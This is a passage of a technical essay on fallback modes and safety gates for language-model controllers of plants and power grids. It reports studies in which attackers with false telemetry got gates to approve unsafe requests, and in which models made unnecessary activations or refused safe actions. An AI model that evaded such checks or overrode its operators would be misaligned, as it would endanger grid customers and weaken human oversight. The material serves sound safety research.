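Several useful stages, ordered as a ladder, lie between full control by the model and a shutdown. *ARC-2* (2026), a governance proposal for robots, treats withdrawing a machine's authority and physically stopping it as separate decisions, each with its own risks.

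The dry-air plant in Daejeon is a good example because Joo and Kim give its limits and response times. The setpoint ranges, ten-minute prompts, five-refusal limit and return to baseline below come from their experiment. The rest is illustrative, and an owner would have to set the triggers and times by testing.

| Step | Trigger | Longest stay | Condition for climbing back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full authority: humidity setpoint 3–7%, supply air 15–21 °C | Normal operation | No limit | Already at the top |
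| Smaller set of actions: only small moves toward the baseline setpoints | Three refusals in a row, a doubtful sensor, or a reported change that is missing from the log | 8 hours, then ordinary control | Cause fixed, then 2 hours without a refusal or false report |
| Hold the last good setpoints | Five refusals in a row, or no usable answer to a prompt | 20 minutes, then ordinary control | A valid answer based on fresh readings; return to the smaller set |
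| Ordinary automatic control at baseline setpoints | A time limit expires, or an operator takes over | No limit | An operator restores the smaller set after finding the cause |
| Orderly shutdown | The local loops can't keep the plant within its limits | Until a person restarts it | Repair and inspection; restart under ordinary control |

The plant doesn't have to pass through every step. If a fan fails, it should go straight to ordinary control or shutdown.

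A reduced mode needs its own explicit limits, as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) argues for robots. In a data-centre example from *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), the controller may not increase power use, move computing jobs or change routing when the digital twin that normally checks its actions is unavailable. In Daejeon, the owner should also tell the model its limits in advance. The models in the experiment discovered their limits through refusals, and would often have triggered the second step just by exploring.

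"Last good" has to mean the last setpoints under which the plant stayed within its limits, which may not be the last ones the model wrote. Humidity and temperature setpoints should come from the same moment, since a pair that never ran together may not work.

How long to hold them depends on the fastest variable. A supply-air setpoint that is 3 °C wrong eventually shifts the chamber by about 0.5 °C, but with a time constant of three hours the shift after 20 minutes is

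0.5 × (1 − e^(−20/180)) ≈ 0.05 °C

The hold could be much longer if only temperature mattered. But changes to the humidity setpoint brought the dew point into its target band within 15 to 21 minutes, so a bad setpoint could cause most of its damage in that time.

Industrial controllers already have a way to fall back to ordinary control. Yokogawa's *Mode Shedding upon Computer Failure*, part of a transmitter manual, describes a controller whose setpoint must be renewed by a supervising computer within a set time. If the computer doesn't renew it, the controller switches to a local automatic mode or to manual. With "normal return", the controller keeps the remote mode as its target so it can return automatically, while "no return" drops that target. Rockwell Automation's *PPID shed settings* similarly let an engineer hold the last output or use a preset one after an output failure, and keep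 that choice in force until somebody resets it. Automatic return suits a brief network fault, but after false reports or repeated refusals, a person should decide whether to restore remote control.

Shutdown also has to happen in sequence. The Daejeon plant heats one stream of air to about 130 °C, so the heaters should be turned off before the fans. The plant has already had one cascade of stops at low airflow, which began with a humidity reading held at 0%.

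Nuclear plants have a strict timetable for shutting down a reactor. NRC's *Limiting Condition for Operation (LCO) Applicability*, a document from the US nuclear regulator's files on one reactor design, covers a reactor that breaks an operating condition when no other listed remedy applies. Operators get one hour to prepare, partly to arrange the loss of power with the grid's dispatcher. They then have fixed deadlines for reaching each lower operating mode, up to 37 hours in total, and may stop the shutdown if they fix the problem. The rules make exceptions, such as when the water in the spent-fuel pool is too low while staff are moving fuel. Staff then stop moving the fuel instead, because shutting down the reactor would not help the pool.

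Where stopping is safe, a system can stop first and then try to recover. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) has a robot brake, back up to its last good position, plan again, and finally ask a person to take over. It also recommends that developers report how often the robot uses each step alongside its collision rate, because a robot that stays safe only by stopping repeatedly is not useful.

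Specifying what evidence should restore a system to full status is harder than specifying what should trigger a downgrade. *ARC* (2026) proposes that a robot in an institution with vulnerable people complete at least 400 supervised hours before it gets full status, with at most 0.25 interventions per 100 hours and no serious unresolved incident. It presents these numbers as proposals, not tested optima. They allow one intervention in 400 hours, so a robot that needs an average of 1.2 per 100 hours would still pass about one time in 20.

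### Who certifies the recovery policy?

The obvious objection to a learned recovery policy is that it is another neural network. ReGuard is a language model with further training, so if nobody can certify the original model, it is hard to see how anyone could certify ReGuard. The recovery policy also has to work in rare and dangerous states, where real data is scarcest.

ReGuard's results support the objection. Its monitor overestimated the system's ability to recover. It blocked only about 1% of the moves from which the best fallback could have recovered, but it also approved 44% of the moves after which ReGuard's own fallback failed. The 18.8% failure rate also exceeds the 10% that even the lowest integrity level in IEC 61508 allows. Some of the starting positions may have been unrecoverable, since the guardrail with exact information failed in 13.2% of runs. ReGuard comes with no formal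 guarantee, and it needs a simulator that predicts harm reliably.

A learned fallback is still somewhat easier to assess than the model it supervises. It has one narrow job, and engineers can leave it unchanged when a supplier updates the main model. They can also run it through thousands of simulated emergencies. But these tests don't prove that the fallback is safe, and their reliability depends on how accurate the simulator is.

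### Limiting recovery to proven actions

A better approach is to let the learned policy choose only among actions that engineers have already proved safe under stated conditions. Simple software checks those conditions before an action runs. If they don't hold, or the policy picks nothing, a default action runs instead. A bad choice can then waste energy or reduce production, but it can't take the plant outside its limits, provided the proofs and checks are right.

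*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* uses a braking manoeuvre as its safe default. Engineers verify in advance that the robot can brake safely from every state in its operating range, so it never has to plan a new way to stop.

The mixing unit shows how much a fixed list can help. With the weakened pump, GPT-4o-mini correctly chose the bypass route but then also switched on the main pump. It made 71 unnecessary activations out of 184. Those errors could not have happened if the model had chosen only the route and ordinary software had switched on the equipment for it. Vyas and colleagues recommend a similar restriction. Such a restriction would not have fixed the faulty-sensor runs, in which the model took the bypass although the main route still worked, but that overreaction is much less serious.

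As in Simplex, each action must also end in a state from which the default still works. Someone has to certify the logic that chooses between the model, the list and the default. *ARC-2* leaves open whether withdrawing a machine's authority is itself a safety function that needs an integrity rating. If it is, the switching logic should be a few simple rules in the plant's own controller, without a language model.

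The restriction gives up some of the appeal of recovery, because a fixed list can't contain a new answer to a fault that nobody foresaw. The learned policy can still combine known actions in an unexpected order, and it can propose something new for a person to consider while the default runs. Proofs also go out of date when the plant changes. If a maintenance crew removes the bypass pump, the bypass route has to come off the list before the next fault, or the policy may choose an action the plant can no longer carry out.

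## Is there a safe state to fall back to?

A default action is only as good as the condition it leaves the plant in. An industrial furnace has an obvious safe state because it can shut off its gas. The owner may lose a batch of product, but the cold furnace can sit for a month without hurting anyone.

A power grid has no safe off state, because shutting it down causes a blackout, which stops water pumps, traffic lights and medical equipment in people's homes. While the grid runs, supply has to match demand almost exactly at every moment, because the wires store no useful amount of energy. A grid controller's fallback therefore has to keep the grid running, and each of the usual options works only under certain conditions and for a limited time.

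### What a grid has to keep within limits

Frequency shows whether supply matches demand. North American generators turn in step at a speed that gives 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz. If demand exceeds supply, the missing energy comes out of the spinning rotors, and they slow down. Just after a loss of supply, the frequency falls at a rate of about

df/dt = f₀ × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

Here f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the missing power and S is the total rating of the generators. The inertia constant, H, is how many seconds the spinning machines could supply their full rated output from stored energy alone. On Shamseldein's test grid, H was about 5.2 seconds with the original generators and 3.1 seconds after wind turbines had replaced 14 of them.

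Suppose a grid with 30,000 MW of generators suddenly loses 1,000 MW. With an inertia constant (H) of 5.2 seconds, the frequency would fall from 60 hertz at 0.19 hertz per second and reach 59.4 hertz, where that test grid starts to cut off customers, in about 3 seconds. With H at 3.1 seconds, it would take about 2 seconds. Other generators normally respond in time to stop the fall, but no language model could respond that quickly.

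Voltage depends more on local conditions. Engineers express it as a fraction of the rated value, so 1.05 per unit means 5% above that value. It falls when lines are heavily loaded and can rise when they are lightly loaded. Operators keep it within a few per cent of the rated value by adjusting generators and switching devices such as capacitors in or out.

Lines also have a thermal limit, because current heats them. Researchers usually write the loading as ρ, the flow divided by the limit, so an overloaded line has a ρ above 1. If the overload lasts too long, protective equipment disconnects the line. Its power immediately moves to the remaining lines, which may overload in turn, so a single fault can grow into a blackout.

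To prevent that, operators follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any one element, such as a line or a generator. For example, two parallel lines may each carry 60 MW, within their individual limits of 100 MW, but if one fails, the other has to carry 120 MW. To satisfy the rule, the operator has to limit the pair to 100 MW in total. A grid can therefore have every reading within limits and still be one failure away from an overload, which makes it hard to judge whether leaving it alone is safe.

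### Changing nothing

Researchers can use Grid2Op, an open-source simulator, to measure how long a power grid stays safe when its operator does nothing. The French grid operator RTE developed it for a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. A software agent watches a simulated grid, usually in five-minute steps, and may switch lines or rearrange the connections inside substations. Most studies also run an agent that does nothing, for comparison. *Design and implementation of an environment* (2021) describes perhaps the simplest case, a toy grid with four lines that can carry 100 MW each. When one customer's demand rises by 50 MW and the agent does nothing, a line overloads.

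An overloaded line disconnects if the overload lasts too long. Under the default settings in Grid2Op's *Parameters*, a line may spend two steps above its limit before the simulator disconnects it. *HUGO* (2024) says lines disconnect after three consecutive steps, and *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) gives 15 minutes as an example. If the flow reaches a second, higher limit, such as twice the line's rating, the line disconnects immediately. It then stays out of service for ten steps by default, or for several hours in some competitions. So once a line is overloaded, doing nothing is safe for 10 to 15 minutes at most, and the same would apply to the no-op that follows a refusal by TwinGridShield.

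Before any overload, doing nothing can keep a grid running for much longer. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) tested agents on a 14-bus grid for up to 28 days. The do-nothing agent lasted an average of 847 of the 8,064 steps, or just under three days. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) used a similar grid with a three-week limit. *RL for Mitigating Cascading Failures* (Dwivedi, Tajer and colleagues, 2024) and *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) both used a 36-bus grid.

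| Study | Grid | Longest possible run | Doing nothing | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zetto and colleagues | 14 buses | 28 days | 2.9 days | 27.6 days |
| Dmitruka and Freivalds | 14 buses | 21 days | 5.5 days | 16.4 days |
| Dwivedi and colleagues | 36 buses | 28 days | 16.4 days | 23.5 days |
| Zhang, Shen and colleagues | 36 buses | 7 days | 1.3 to 4.2 days, depending on the month | At least 6.7 days |

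Run lengths varied widely around the averages. Of the 100 do-nothing runs by Dmitruka and Freivalds, 26 lasted a week and only three lasted the full three weeks. In one that failed early, a single overloaded line set off a cascade at about step 500, less than two days in.

A run ends as soon as any customer loses supply, so these numbers are not times to a total blackout. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the simulator itself handles voltage control and the balance between generation and demand. "Doing nothing" in Grid2Op therefore means leaving the connections alone while the rest of the automation carries on. If a model that also scheduled the generators stopped sending commands, the grid would probably get into difficulty much sooner. The last row of the table overstates the trained agent's performance, because the monthly comparison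 used weeks in which it had performed best. A language model helped train that agent by suggesting better actions for its worst decisions, but the language model played no part in running the grid.

Acting badly can be worse than not acting. One agent trained by Zetto and colleagues lasted only 89 steps, about seven hours. In the study by Dwivedi and colleagues, an agent based on mathematical optimisation switched lines in 88% of its decisions and lasted 14 days, two fewer than the agent that did nothing. The scoring of the 2020 competition reflected this. According to *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021), an immediate blackout scored −100, doing nothing scored 0 and completing the week scored 80, with up to 20 more points for cheaper operation. The winner averaged 59.26 in the track where an opponent kept disconnecting lines.

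Strong agents act only when a line approaches its limit. A competitor introduced this "warning flag" in 2019, and Zetto and colleagues found it in all later competition solutions. They set their own threshold at a loading of 0.98, and Dwivedi and colleagues used 0.95. *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (2024) uses 0.97 to avoid hyperactive behaviour. Each switching operation sends power down other lines. It also limits what else the agent can do, because the rules usually allow changes to only one substation and one line per step and may make the agent wait before changing the same equipment again. When no line is close to its limit, the agent has little to gain from taking that risk.

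The threshold also leaves some time to act. If a line at 97% gains one percentage point per step, it passes 100% after 20 minutes and opens about 10 minutes later, so an agent that starts looking for a remedy at 97% has roughly half an hour.

Holding back above the threshold is useful only if the agent still acts when it needs to. Dwivedi and colleagues trained some agents with a penalty for switching. Their best agent, trained with the help of power-flow calculations, did nothing in 47% of its decisions and lasted slightly longer than the same design without the penalty. With the same penalty, an agent that had explored at random during training did nothing in 93% of its decisions, and its average run fell from 20.6 days to 17.1.

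A loading threshold also misses the danger in the two-line example. Both lines carry 60% of their limit, so an agent with a 97% threshold would do nothing, although losing either line would overload the other. *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* includes an agent that simulates the loss of individual lines, but it also starts checking only once a line has passed 97%. On a real grid, a gate should run the N-1 check before it permits a no-op, and treat a failed check as a reason to act or call the operator.

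### Holding the last setpoint

The effect of holding the last setpoint depends on what the setpoint controls. If it is a voltage, the generator's local controller keeps adjusting the machine, and the old value may remain suitable all day. If it is an output of 400 MW, the generator keeps producing 400 MW even if demand changes.

Suppose a model schedules the generators on a weekday morning, when demand is climbing by 20 MW a minute, and then stops answering. After 15 minutes the held outputs fall 300 MW short. Automatic generation control covers the gap from reserve capacity. With 600 MW in reserve, it can do so for half an hour, but by then nothing is left to replace a failed power station. If the largest station produces 400 MW, the operator should keep at least that much, so the hold is safe for only 10 minutes:

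(600 − 400) / 20 = 10 minutes

In the middle of the night, when demand hardly changes, the same hold could last for hours.

Storage puts a stricter limit on how long the system can hold the model's last outputs. A battery discharging at 50 MW with 100 MWh left will be empty in two hours, and the grid will then lose 50 MW at once. The hold should also end if a line or generator fails, because the model chose those outputs for the grid as it was before the failure.

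### Cutting off customers

Load shedding means disconnecting some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. Relays do this automatically when the frequency falls too far. If the grid loses 1,000 MW of generation, shedding 1,000 MW of demand restores the balance. Operators can also shed load to relieve overloaded lines, as they could have done around Cleveland and Akron in 2003.

Shedding load is a safe default for the grid only when supply or line capacity is short, and it is never harmless to customers. Most households can manage without power for an hour or two, but someone on a home ventilator can manage only until the battery runs out. Operators facing a long shortage therefore rotate the cuts. A controller that shed load whenever its language model stopped responding would turn every internet fault into a power cut, so load shedding should be the last resort, and conventional relays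 should carry it out.

Shedding load can also be the wrong remedy. Removing demand raises both frequency and voltage, which helps when they are too low but can make things worse when the voltage is already too high.

### Returning to automatic control

Ordinary automatic control is the best general fallback of the five because it keeps responding as demand changes. In one set of Shamseldein's tests, the accumulated control error stayed small under automatic generation control even though the gate rejected 95% to 100% of the proposals from a separately trained version of the transformer. The frequency also held at 60 hertz after the loss of each of the 20 largest generators. Both results are less impressive than they sound, because the simulator forces the grid to balance.

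The fallback, ordinary control, appeared to damp power swings better than the transformer it replaced. Power on that grid tends to swing between New York and New England, and a higher damping ratio means the swings die out faster. In a linear analysis, ordinary control raised the ratio from 0.0098 to 0.0222, while the transformer added no damping. Shamseldein cautions, however, that a linear method cannot capture how the transformer works.

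Automatic generation control can keep running for hours if people schedule enough generation, but it does not reroute power around an overloaded line or lower a high voltage. If a model stops responding while relieving an overload, returning to automatic control does not stop the line's 10-to-15-minute timer, and someone else has to relieve the overload before it runs out.

### Disconnecting from the grid

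When a solar farm or data centre disconnects, the grid suddenly loses supply or demand. Disconnecting still looks like an excellent safe state to the owner, because it protects the equipment and a data centre can run on batteries and diesel. Three events show what happens when many sites disconnect at once. None of them involved a language model. In each, ordinary protective equipment disconnected the sites according to fixed rules.

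The first happened in southern California on 16 August 2016, when the Blue Cut wildfire caused 13 faults on 500-kilovolt lines and two on 287-kilovolt lines, according to *Recent Bulk Power System Disturbances Involving Solar PV* by ESIG, an association of grid engineers. Protection systems cleared the faults as intended, but during one of them, solar farms over a wide area cut their output by about 1,200 MW.

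Solar panels feed the grid through inverters, electronic converters with their own protection. The fault briefly distorted the voltage wave, and some inverters almost instantly calculated a false frequency from it and stopped. Others stopped because they were set to do so whenever the voltage left the range from 0.9 to 1.1 per unit, as ESIG's *The Bluecut Fire and the Inadvertent Loss of 1200 MW* explains. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's grids, published the official investigation, *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017), and then alerted the industry about inverter settings.

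The second event, in Virginia on 10 July 2024, involved demand instead of supply. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025) traces it to a surge protector that failed on a 230-kilovolt line at about 7 p.m. The line's automatic equipment tried to reconnect it several times, and each attempt hit the same fault. This produced six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Each lasted between 42 and 66 milliseconds and lowered the nearby voltage to between 0.25 and 0.40 per unit.

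A data centre can easily survive such a dip. Its batteries take over instantly, and many systems return to the grid when the voltage recovers. But some data centres also count the dips, and typically three within a minute switch the site to its backup supply until somebody reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand dropped off the grid at that moment and stayed off for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, all of it from data centres.

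The consequences were mild. Frequency rose to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage reached 1.07 per unit, and operators switched off capacitors to lower it. NERC attributes most of the loss to the interaction between the line's reconnection attempts and the data centres' counting rule. Both designs were reasonable, and testing either system alone would not have revealed a mistake.

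On 28 April 2025, power plant disconnections contributed to the collapse of the grid in mainland Spain and Portugal. Voltage in Spain had been rising, and at 12:32:57 plants in the south began to disconnect, removing more than 2,000 MW within about 20 seconds. Each loss left the grid less able to hold the voltage down, so more plants reached their limits and disconnected. Frequency fell, and the links to France disconnected. The grid had collapsed by 12:33:24, and restoration lasted into the next morning. Experts working for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set out this sequence in a factual report in October 2025. Automatic load shedding operated in both countries but could not stop the collapse, since a shortage of supply was not the original problem. Spain's operator has since run the grid more cautiously, at extra cost.

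How long a site can safely stay disconnected therefore depends on both the site and the grid. The site can stay off for as long as its fuel lasts, or indefinitely if it is a solar farm. The grid can absorb the loss only if the loss is no larger than operators have planned for, and whether it can is usually clear within seconds.

### Ride-through rules

Ride-through rules address this by requiring equipment to stay connected through a disturbance of a given depth and duration. A site may still disconnect if the voltage is so low for so long that staying connected would damage its equipment, but not merely because a dip looks unusual.

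Solar and wind were the first to get ride-through standards. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern US, approved voluntary ride-through guidelines for inverters in 2019. FERC, the US energy regulator, approved a mandatory national standard for inverters, PRC-029-1, in July 2025, almost nine years after the Blue Cut fire.

Data centres are still at an earlier stage. On 16 July 2026, FERC ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards for what it calls computational loads by the end of the year. Six days later, PJM had its largest event of this kind. At 7:56 a.m., a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia out of service, and data centres using 2,970 MW moved to backup power. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused data centres using another 1,099 MW to move off the grid. PJM's total demand fell by about 3,800 MW, from 99,984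 to 96,205. Operators brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, where the standard allows 30, and PJM reported no significant effect on reliability. Its preliminary account is still worrying, because the first group's fallback triggered the second's, and the loss was two and a half times as large as in 2024.

By mid-October, NERC's proposed standards had passed their final ballot. They would cover computational loads of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kV or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). But NERC's first set of standards does not specify how deep a voltage dip a data centre must ride through. PJM expects those requirements in 2027, so as of early December 2026 the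 US still has no mandatory national ride-through rule for data centres.

Texas has moved faster with its own standard, and the first sites built to it are about to open. Cooper (2026), in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*, takes this as proof that firm rules do not hold back construction. Cooper runs ON.energy, a supplier with an interest in such rules. The sites also have not yet experienced a serious fault.

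### When many sites fall back together

Language models could make this kind of coincidence more likely. Many plants may rent the same model from one supplier, and if the service fails, all their requests will time out within the same few minutes. An update to that model could change how all of them interpret an alarm. Plants with different models might still copy one gate design, with the same age limit for sensor readings and the same number of refusals before the fallback takes over. A counter that trips after five refusals is much like the data centres' counter, which tripped after three dips.

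Buying from different suppliers would help with outages but might not be enough. NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbance Analysis* (2018) summarises data on the Blue Cut fire covering 26 solar developments, with inverters from 10 manufacturers. The inverters shared a measurement method and a range of settings.

Few language models control equipment yet, and there is no known case of this happening with them, so the argument rests on analogy. Suppose ten data centres of 100 MW each draw power from the 30,000 MW grid described earlier. At each site, a language model manages cooling and power, and if it fails to answer, the site switches to its own generators. Grid operators have enough fast-acting reserve to absorb a sudden loss of 400 MW of demand.

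If one site leaves, the grid loses 100 MW of demand. With H at 5.2 seconds, frequency starts to rise by 0.02 hertz per second, and the reserve is four times the loss. A gate at the site could simulate the move on a network twin and correctly approve it. The gates at the other nine sites would do the same, because each twin models the rest of the grid as unchanged. If all ten sites leave at once, the grid loses 1,000 MW of demand, which exceeds the reserve by 600 MW, and frequency rises ten times as fast. Other generators may then disconnect to protect themselves, and the voltage around the data centres may rise far enough to cause more customers to disconnect.

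The sites' own records would give no warning. Suppose each site falls back in 1% of five-minute periods. If the causes are independent, the chance that five or more do so in the same period, which is enough to exceed the reserve, is about

252 × 0.01⁵ × 0.99⁵ ≈ 1 in 40 million

where 252 is the number of ways to choose five sites from ten. If all the fallbacks come from outages at one shared supplier, the chance is 1 in 100, or almost three times a day. Every site logs the same 1% in both cases. Only somebody who compares the times at which the ten sites fell back can tell the difference.

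The N-1 rule also misses this if planners count the ten sites as separate elements, because their common cause of failure effectively makes them one element of 1,000 MW. NERC makes a similar point about the Virginia event, where planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station but not for such a large loss of demand. A gate could apply the same idea by simulating its action as if every site that shares its model or rules took it at the same time. Here, it would test a loss of 1,000 MW and reject the move.

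Rejecting it is useful only if the site has something else to do. Here the best alternative is to stay on the grid and let conventional controls run the cooling, since a site doesn't need to disconnect from a healthy power supply just because its language model stops responding. A site that does have to leave the grid can often do so gradually. If each of the ten sites reduces its demand over 10 minutes, total demand falls by 100 MW a minute, which operators can match if they can reduce generation that fast. Random delays also spread the change, but with only ten sites, several may still pick the same minute.

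Protection against physical damage has to act immediately at every site, because an overheating transformer can't wait out a delay. The delays should apply only to fallbacks that start because the model is unresponsive, slow or uncertain. They also need to work without communication between the sites, since a network fault may be why the model stopped responding. For example, the operator could agree in advance that four particular sites may leave immediately and that the other six must stay for at least half an hour.

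Reconnecting needs the same care as disconnecting. If the supplier restores its service and all ten sites reconnect within a minute, the grid must suddenly supply an extra 1,000 MW. NERC therefore advises operators to agree with large customers on how fast they may reconnect.

Many sites can also fail to act at the same time. An operator with an overloaded line might ask ten sites to reduce demand by 10 MW each. If all ten run the same gate and it rejects the request because of the same outdated reading, the operator gets none of the 100 MW, and the line's timer keeps running. Each refusal would look cautious in that site's log. To find such problems in advance, engineers would have to disconnect the model from all the sites at once in a simulator, because testing one site at a time would show nothing wrong.

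## Do stricter gates make the grid safer, or only refuse more?

Ten gates that all reject a request because of the same outdated reading are strict, but they don't make the grid safer. Xia's November 2026 simulator study is the most direct evidence so far on the trade-off between the two kinds of gate error, because it measured both on the same requests.

### Releasing solar power near a voltage limit

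On sunny days, solar power flowing back from homes and businesses raises the voltage on local wires. To keep the voltage within its limits, the local grid operator caps the power that each solar system may export. When the grid has room to spare, the operator has to decide which caps to raise. The study concerns this decision, which a language model could make.

A request to raise the caps is safe if every voltage on the network then stays between 0.95 and 1.05 per unit. Approving an unsafe request exposes customers' equipment to excessive voltage, while rejecting a safe one wastes solar power the grid could have carried.

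Xia simulated a feeder (the part of the grid that carries power from a substation to customers) with 123 buses and 26 solar systems totalling 8.13 MW. The operator in the simulation can't see the feeder itself and relies on a separate model of it, the network twin. The twin's data is patchy, as it is on many real feeders. It comes from a few sensors on the main equipment, reports from the solar systems, and load forecasts that are typically off by 30%.

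Each test case is a request to let two to five solar systems, which may use at most a fifth of their available power, use more. Xia chose the amount so that the highest true voltage afterwards would be either just above the limit (1.0505 to 1.065) or just below it (1.04 to 1.0495). Every gate evaluated all 1,654 requests.

The basic gate approves a request if, at every point on the feeder,

v̂ + Δv̂ ≤ 1.05 − δ

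Here v̂ is the estimated voltage now, Δv̂ is the rise the twin predicts, and δ is the margin. The gate also runs standard tests for measurements that contradict each other. With sound data and no margin, it approved 3% of unsafe requests and rejected 3% of safe ones, so an operator who could trust the data would have little reason to make the gate stricter.

### The agent and the gate share their evidence

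The estimate v̂ comes from the same measurements and records that the agent consulted. If the solar systems' telemetry is false, both the agent and the gate can count on spare grid capacity that doesn't exist. Their agreement isn't independent confirmation, because both rely on the same wrong number. Rafy's gate had a related weakness when its twin overstated the line ratings.

Xia tested the gates against an attacker who controls the telemetry from all the solar power systems but not the operator's own sensors or the customers' smart meters. Under this attack, the basic gate approved 95% of the unsafe requests.

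An operator could respond by adding a margin, which makes the gate stricter without telling it anything new. Xia's alternative adds a second check, which replaces the estimate with a smart-meter reading *y*:

y + Δv̂ ≤ 1.05

The request must pass at the four meters where the twin predicts the largest voltage rise. The full version of this gate then carries out a quarter or half of the request as a trial, and releases the rest only if the voltage changes as predicted.

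Suppose the true voltage at one point is 1.043 and the request would raise it by 0.012, to an unsafe 1.055. False telemetry has lowered the estimate to 1.031, so the basic gate predicts 1.043 and approves the request. A 0.5% margin would lower the limit to 1.045, and the gate would still approve the request. The second check uses a smart meter that reads 1.044, so it predicts 1.056 and rejects the request.

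The same check can also reject a safe request. If the true voltage is 1.036, the request would raise it to only 1.048. But a meter that reads 0.003 too high gives a prediction of 1.051. These are the error rates that Xia measured:

| Gate | Safe requests rejected, sound data | Unsafe requests approved, false solar data |
|---|---|---|
| Basic check | 3% | 95% |
| Basic check with a 0.5% margin | 51% | 71% |
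| Basic check with a 1% margin | 100% | 22% |
| New readings from the solar systems, compared with the estimate | 3% | 94% |
| Four smart meters, compared with the estimate | 4% | 58% |
| Four smart meters, in place of the estimate | 21% | 3% |
| Four smart meters in place of the estimate, plus a trial step | 22% | 3% |

The 1% margin blocked every safe request when the data was sound, yet approved more than a fifth of the unsafe ones when the data was false. A margin protects only against errors smaller than the margin, and false data can be off by more. The smart-meter gate rejected far fewer safe requests than either margin, and none of the unsafe requests it approved exceeded the limit by more than 0.5%.

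The margins' false rejection rates depend heavily on how Xia chose the requests. A 1% margin lowers the limit to 1.04, and no safe request ended below 1.04, so the gate rejected them all. A 0.5% margin lowers the limit to 1.045, and about 47% of the range from which Xia drew the safe requests is above that. On an ordinary day, most requests would probably end further from the limit. If only one safe request in ten came this close and the gates approved all the others, the 0.5% margin would reject about 5% of safe requests and the smart-meter gate about 2%. The meters would still be better than the margin, but the operator would gain much less from them.

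### More meters and better meters

Adding meters reduces unsafe approvals but increases false rejections:

| Smart meters read | Unsafe requests approved, false solar data | Safe requests rejected, sound data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 11% |
| 4 | 3% | 22% |
| 16 | 0.2% | 37% |

Each extra meter is another chance for a reading error to push a safe request over the limit. If every meter were as likely as the first to do so, and the errors were independent, sixteen meters would reject 1 − 0.89¹⁶, or about 84%, of safe requests. The real increase was smaller, probably because the gate reads the most affected points first and the rise is smaller at the later ones. The best number of meters depends on how harmful it is to reject a safe request and how harmful it is to approve an unsafe one.

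More accurate meters reduce both errors at once, as better information does for the bank's fraud check. When Xia lowered the meters' fixed error from 0.5% to 0.1%, unsafe approvals with false solar data fell from 4.0% to 1.4%, and false rejections fell from 36% to 9%. (These figures are for four meters without the trial step.)

How the gate uses the readings also matters. Xia fed the same four readings into the operator's estimate of the whole feeder, which also included the false solar data, and they corrected only about a sixth of the error. When Xia tuned both gates to the same target for false rejections, the gate that used this estimate approved 32% of unsafe requests, compared with 8% for the direct check. Giving the solar telemetry very little weight in the estimate reduced that share to 10%, but the operator would have to know beforehand which source to distrust. The estimate did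 better than the direct check when only one group of solar systems sent false data, because the remaining sound data could outweigh the false data.

Xia also ran a harder test, in which the attacker knew how each gate worked and tailored the false data to it. The test used 300 new cases, 143 of them unsafe. The smart-meter gate at first approved 87% of the unsafe requests, because part of its prediction still relied on the shared evidence. Xia replaced that part with values the operator had set, and the share fell to 20%, the lowest of any gate. The gate that fed its meter readings into the estimate still approved 78% after the same correction. A more inventive attacker might get more unsafe requests approved.

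### When the records are wrong

Smart meters help less when the mistake is in the operator's records. A typical feeder has three live wires, called phases, and a small solar system usually connects to one of them. If the records list the wrong phase, the twin adds the extra power to the wrong wire. The meters don't fully correct this, because the operator uses the same records to look up which phase a meter is on.

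With a wrong phase label, the basic gate approved 42% of unsafe requests. The smart meters reduced this to 28%, and the trial step reduced it to 12%. The trial step helps because it tests the twin's prediction against what the grid does. Unsafe approvals also fell when Xia tested other errors in the records, from 24% to 10% for a line with a higher impedance than recorded, and from 12% to 3% for a solar system whose voltage control was off but recorded as on.

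Margins look much better in this test. A 0.5% margin approved 13% of unsafe requests when phase labels were wrong and none with the other two kinds of error, so it did about as well as the smart meters and trial step, or better. A stricter gate therefore makes the grid safer when the errors are accidental and small. But the margin also rejected 51% of safe requests, which would be a lot of unnecessary refusals to accept because of records that a crew could correct.

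When the records contained a large error, with a switch listed in the wrong position, the tests for contradictory measurements prevented every unsafe approval, but the gate also rejected every safe request. It would keep doing so until somebody corrected the record. An operator who saw only a refusal might loosen the gate instead, so the refusal message should name the failed test.

### A second model or a second source

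Many designers try to strengthen a gate by asking another language model to check the first. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, compared this with checking another source of data. Their agents managed simulated computer systems, with tasks such as restarting jobs and changing access rights. Two checks had to agree before an action went ahead, and these are the shares of unsafe actions that passed both:

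| | Both checks use the same data source | Second check uses an independent source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model for both checks | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Different model for the second check | 62.9% | 22.9% |

A new data source helped much more than a new model. Asking one model three times about the same data and taking the majority answer left about 33% of tasks ending in an unsafe action, the same as with a single check. Different models may also be less independent than they seem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer.

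The second model also blocked useful work. With an independent source and one model, the system completed 45.3% of tasks safely without a person's help. Using a different model for the second check reduced this to 27.5%, because that model rejected most safe actions as well. The checking models had only about 4 billion parameters, so larger ones would probably approve fewer unsafe actions and reject fewer safe ones.

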